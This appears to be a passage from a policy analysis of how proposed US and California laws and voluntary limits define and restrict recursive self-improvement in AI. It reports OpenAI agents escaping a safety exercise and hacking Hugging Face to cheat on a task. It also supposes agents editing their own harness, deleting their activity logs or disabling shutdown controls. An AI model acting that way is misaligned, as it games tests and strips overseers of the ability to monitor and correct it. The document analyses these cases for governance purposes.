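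The Institute doesn't apply this definition consistently. It says the property is already emerging in AI companies, where systems "increasingly automate portions of their own development pipelines". This is automated AI research, which meets the second part of the definition only if the result improves the next round of work. The launch announcement also combines two different views of how fast progress will be. The Institute expects many compounding improvements rather than a single breakthrough, while Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says self-improvement will compress years of development into days.

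In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, project lead Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The company thresholds leave out configurations. The same model is a coding assistant when an engineer reviews its changes, and part of a closed loop when it can adopt them itself. A developer can check those permissions on the first day, without waiting months for data on the pace of progress. However, permissions don't show how much the changes achieve. The Institute's definition relies on the word "meaningfully" for that, and anyone who turns it into a number will have to decide how to treat systems just below the threshold, such as one that scores 1.97 when the threshold is 2.

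## What laws, bills and voluntary limits would cover

A company can reword its own threshold when a hard case comes up, as Anthropic did in July. Lawmakers have less room to do this, because people need to know in advance what a law forbids, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison under one proposed federal law. Most measures aimed at self-improving AI were still proposals in early December 2026, and some had no public text.

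### The scientists' red line and the bills in Congress

The oldest of these definitions comes from a group of scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on red lines for AI. One of these, which has no legal force, is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so a successor counts even if it shares no weights with the system that built it.

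Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants a federal ban on AI models that "recursively self-improve", according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). His bill would also prohibit models that by themselves alter their core objectives or the controls for containing them and shutting them down. Both prohibitions would stay in force until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency approves the activity. At the end of September, Khanna had not introduced the bill and had shared only a summary, with CNBC. The summary, as reported, does not define "recursively self-improve". The ban would already apply to Anthropic under Clark's "prosaic" version of the term from June, but to nothing that exists under the definition in Anthropic's essay from the same month.

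A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence, however it was produced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that meets either of two tests. The first is that its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify it to reach that level. The second is that it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is much broader than the usual definition because it includes systems that only match humans, while superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human level. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and companies that evade the ban would face a "corporate death penalty".

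The bill treats self-improvement as one of several warning signs. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. The full text had not been released when Sanders announced his plans, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, but it did not yet have a number.

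The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses "self-improving" only in its title. Its operative text covers the ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system, which is automated AI research. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the bill, which PolicyRisk lists as H.R. 10180.

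The Monitoring Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, to track trends in this ability. It would not ban anything. Before NIST could agree to test a model, the developer would have to promise to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped develop it. That could include the company's own metrics, an estimate of how much of the work AI did "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the model can do AI research on its own. These conditions bind NIST, so a developer that declines the agreement would not have to disclose anything.

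The sponsors' urgency came partly from a different kind of failure, in which AI systems escaped their tests. Sanders's announcement referred to the OpenAI agents that escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, also cites a system that broke out of its test environment. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were cheating on a task, not improving themselves, so even a perfectly enforced ban on self-improvement would not have stopped them.

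### California's bills and the rules already in place

On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Becker expects the bill to apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name.

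Focal News described recursive self-improvement in three ways within two days. That first article describes it as AI systems building more capable successors. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes it as AI that can improve itself "without human intervention". *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) describes it as AI models building future ones. If engineers direct Claude as it writes training code for the next Claude, their work would fall outside the second definition but arguably within the other two.

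*RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of the bill by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes the limits as applying to AI research and development, which suggests that the bill covers much more than closed loops. It also identifies minimum spending on safety and security, and possible speed limits or even absolute limits on capability.

State senator Jerry McNerney has proposed an outright pause, SB 11. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls it a temporary moratorium on "self-improving artificial intelligence", while Focal News describes its target as recursive self-improvement technology. An agent that rewrites its own prompts is self-improving in the everyday sense, so the bill's scope depends heavily on how it defines the term. None of the California bills is law. The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California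 state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

Existing rules address recursive self-improvement through risk assessment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally, which is where automated research takes place. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes catastrophes caused by a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is more direct. It lists self-improvement, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models, among the possible causes of loss of control. A company that signs the code therefore has to consider these processes when it assesses risk, but doesn't have to stop them.

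Congress could still override the states. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists definitions for the federal draft Great American AI Act that include "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and "material modification", but not self-improvement. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could still pre-empt three state laws on frontier developers. Pre-emption would also matter outside those states, because the way California implements SB 53 has consequences for AI governance around the world, as Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*.

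### Five cases

The table applies five of the definitions to cases that differ in what changes and who approves the change. The answers for the Khanna bill and SB 27 are based on published descriptions. The answers for the Sanders and Casar bill cover only the permanent ban, because the temporary pause would stop advanced development regardless of how a company did it. A "yes" under the Monitoring Act means only that NIST could ask about the activity.

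| Case | Scientists' red line | Khanna | Sanders and Casar | Monitoring Act | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot rewrites an essay | No | Probably not | No | No | No |
| A model trains on its own checked solutions | Only if no person approves the training | Unclear | Not for that reason | Probably | Probably |
| An agent edits its own harness | Yes, unless a person approves and assists | Yes for safety controls, otherwise unclear | Probably, as a precursor | Unclear | Probably not |
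| AI writes most of a laboratory's code under human review | No | Unclear | Not for that reason | Yes | Probably |
| A system designs and trains its successor alone | Yes | Almost certainly | Only if its abilities are broad enough | Yes | Yes |

None of the five covers the essay, so fears that a careless law would outlaw ordinary chatbots look exaggerated. The harness is a much harder case. Under the scientists' red line, an agent that adds a reminder to run its tests would need someone's approval. The precursor clause in the Sanders and Casar bill may forbid the whole system, because the agent has shown that it can modify its own functions. If it does, most coding agents that can write to their own configuration files would be illegal.

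The agent could instead delete the line that makes it log its actions. This edit is just as small but far more dangerous. The part of Khanna's bill on containment and shutdown controls comes closest to distinguishing the two edits, because it depends on what the agent changed. It might still not cover the deletion if a log doesn't count as containment. Elsewhere the bill treats logging as a safeguard, and employees who disabled it would face criminal penalties.

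Training on checked solutions is a routine part of building reasoning models. A ban that covered it would stop much of the industry's ordinary work, including low-risk work such as training a small model on arithmetic. SB 27 would probably cover such training at the largest developers, since a model that writes training data for its successor is helping to train another model.

In the fourth case, METR's doubled pace arose while people still directed the research, so a law that defines recursive self-improvement as autonomous would have missed it. The red line has this gap, which widens as human review becomes less thorough, because approval counts even when reviewers don't understand what they are approving.

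Even the fifth case, which comes closest to Good's argument, can fall outside these rules. A system that is superb at machine learning but mediocre in other fields, such as law and medicine, could design its successor alone without matching people across a broad range of tasks. Building a successor is also arguably different from modifying its own functions. The red line explicitly covers new systems, but only those of "similar or greater" ability. An AI that trained a hundred weaker specialists to help with its research would not cross it, though together they might speed up progress more than one successor would.

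### Limits on use and pace

Some proposals name an activity instead of using the word "self". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, identifies the danger as "automated AI R&D", and its article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for members of both houses to address it together. The term covers the fifth case but not the essay. It leaves open how much automation counts, since engineers have automated parts of AI research for years, and a program that searches for good training settings is also automated R&D.

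Other proposals regulate the use of a particular model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, has suggested barring the leading laboratory from using its best model for frontier work. This targets the feedback loop directly, because the strongest model could not help to build a stronger one. It would also narrow the laboratory's lead, so the assumption that one party keeps the gains would be less likely to hold.

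But somebody has to decide who is leading, and the best model may be one that outsiders have never seen. A laboratory near the top would have a reason to understate its results. It could also obey the rule and lose almost nothing by training a slightly weaker version of its best model and using that instead. Howard's limit therefore needs a definition of "best" that covers near-copies.

In November 2026, Amodei announced a simpler limit. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The direct effect on speed is probably small. If a new model makes research 10% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 12.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by little more than a day. If the new model doubled the speed, the delay would be a week. The wait is useful mainly because it gives staff time to look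 for faults in the model before it helps develop its successor, if they use it for that.

SB 27 would require a similar delay by law and let the state lengthen it. Supporters argue that companies can't be left to slow down voluntarily. According to White, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said at the bill's launch that firms skip basic safety practices because they fear falling behind. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Whitesides's office cites the statement as the reason for his bill.

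The main objection is that a country or state that slows down alone may let someone less careful take the lead. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports a deal with China, praised the Sanders and Casar bill for taking the danger seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

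Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 and concedes that its main provisions will attract some very good objections. A year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. His argument depends on that timing, so it would weaken considerably if the returns to research turned out to shrink quickly.

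### What an inspector could verify

Several bills would have outsiders check on AI developers. Khanna wants independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, reporting directly to the new agency. Becker's proposal would have evaluators verify monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between safety and capabilities. How much these auditors and evaluators could establish depends heavily on what each rule requires them to look for.

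Dates are the easiest thing to check. A laboratory's access records show when staff first ran a model and what it ran on, so an auditor could check a 14-day wait in an afternoon if the records are complete. Classifying uses is harder, because the same faster training routine can help a safety team run more experiments and help a capabilities team build the next model. If the rule restricts only capabilities research, an auditor has to judge the purpose of work that the company itself has labeled.

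Limits on computing power have a similar problem. Meters can show how many chips a job used, but not what it was for. A limit set as a share of total computing also grows as the total grows. If a company may devote 20% of its chips to automated research, it may use 20,000 when it has 100,000 chips, and 40,000 after it doubles its stock. Harness edits use so little computing that they would hardly register.

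A record that a person reviewed a change doesn't show how careful the review was. If an engineer approved 400 changes in five hours, the log would show that a person had reviewed all of them, at an average of 45 seconds each. An inspector would learn much more by also seeing the review times and asking the engineer to explain a few randomly chosen changes than by seeing only the percentage of changes reviewed. The Monitoring Act handles this well because it lets NIST ask a company for its estimate of unreviewed work and how it arrived at that estimate.

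Inspectors can also test what a model can do, though nobody has settled how. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that one proposed framework for frontier AI relied on measurements that don't exist. It wrote that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that the framework left the government's testing centre to develop them later with the firms it would measure. A ban on changing a model's "core objectives" would be even harder to enforce, because a neural network contains no written statement of its goals that inspectors could compare before and after a change.

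Inspectors also need to know which companies to inspect. Khanna's agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. This makes sense for training runs that need a large data centre, but the start-ups working on self-modifying agents are not among those four companies.

### A broad term or a narrow one

A broad legal term takes effect early. If a law covers only systems that design their successors alone, it gives officials no information while AI takes over one research task after another, and the first reportable event may be the one they most wanted to prevent. A broad term is also harder to evade. A company can escape a definition that requires full autonomy by keeping a person nominally in charge, or one that depends on the word "self" by calling a retrained model a new product. Techniques also change faster than statutes, and a narrow bill written in 2023 might have focused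 on models that criticise their own answers, which turned out to matter little.

The argument for a narrow term is strongest in laws with severe penalties. An engineer who faces 20 years in prison should be able to tell whether a configuration file that an agent can edit is a "precursor" to superintelligence. Broad prohibitions also spread enforcement thinly over work that everyone does. A 2025 Senate bill used narrower wording. According to the summary in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would have the government assess systems that could "self-modify to circumvent human control", which excludes an agent that only writes itself a reminder to run tests. Congress has not debated the bill on the floor.

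Leaving the definition until later has worked badly before. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyber incidents. Four years after it passed, the incidents they must report still had no settled definition.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a broad term does more harm in a ban than in a reporting duty. A ban that covers a company by mistake forces it to stop legitimate work, while unnecessary reporting only takes some staff time. Reporting duties can therefore use a term as broad as the Monitoring Act's, which covers any AI that helped to develop a frontier model. That bill would be stronger, though, if developers could not avoid its questions by declining a test. Prohibitions work better when they name an act that an inspector can find in a log, such as an agent disabling its own shutdown control or starting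 to train an unauthorised successor.

SB 27 is the hardest to draft because its limits are stricter than a reporting requirement but stop short of a ban. It has to cover work that people still direct, since that work accounts for most of the acceleration so far, and define it precisely enough for an evaluator to count the chips involved. Its drafters will have to decide, for instance, whether an hour that Claude spends fixing a crashed training job counts towards the cap.
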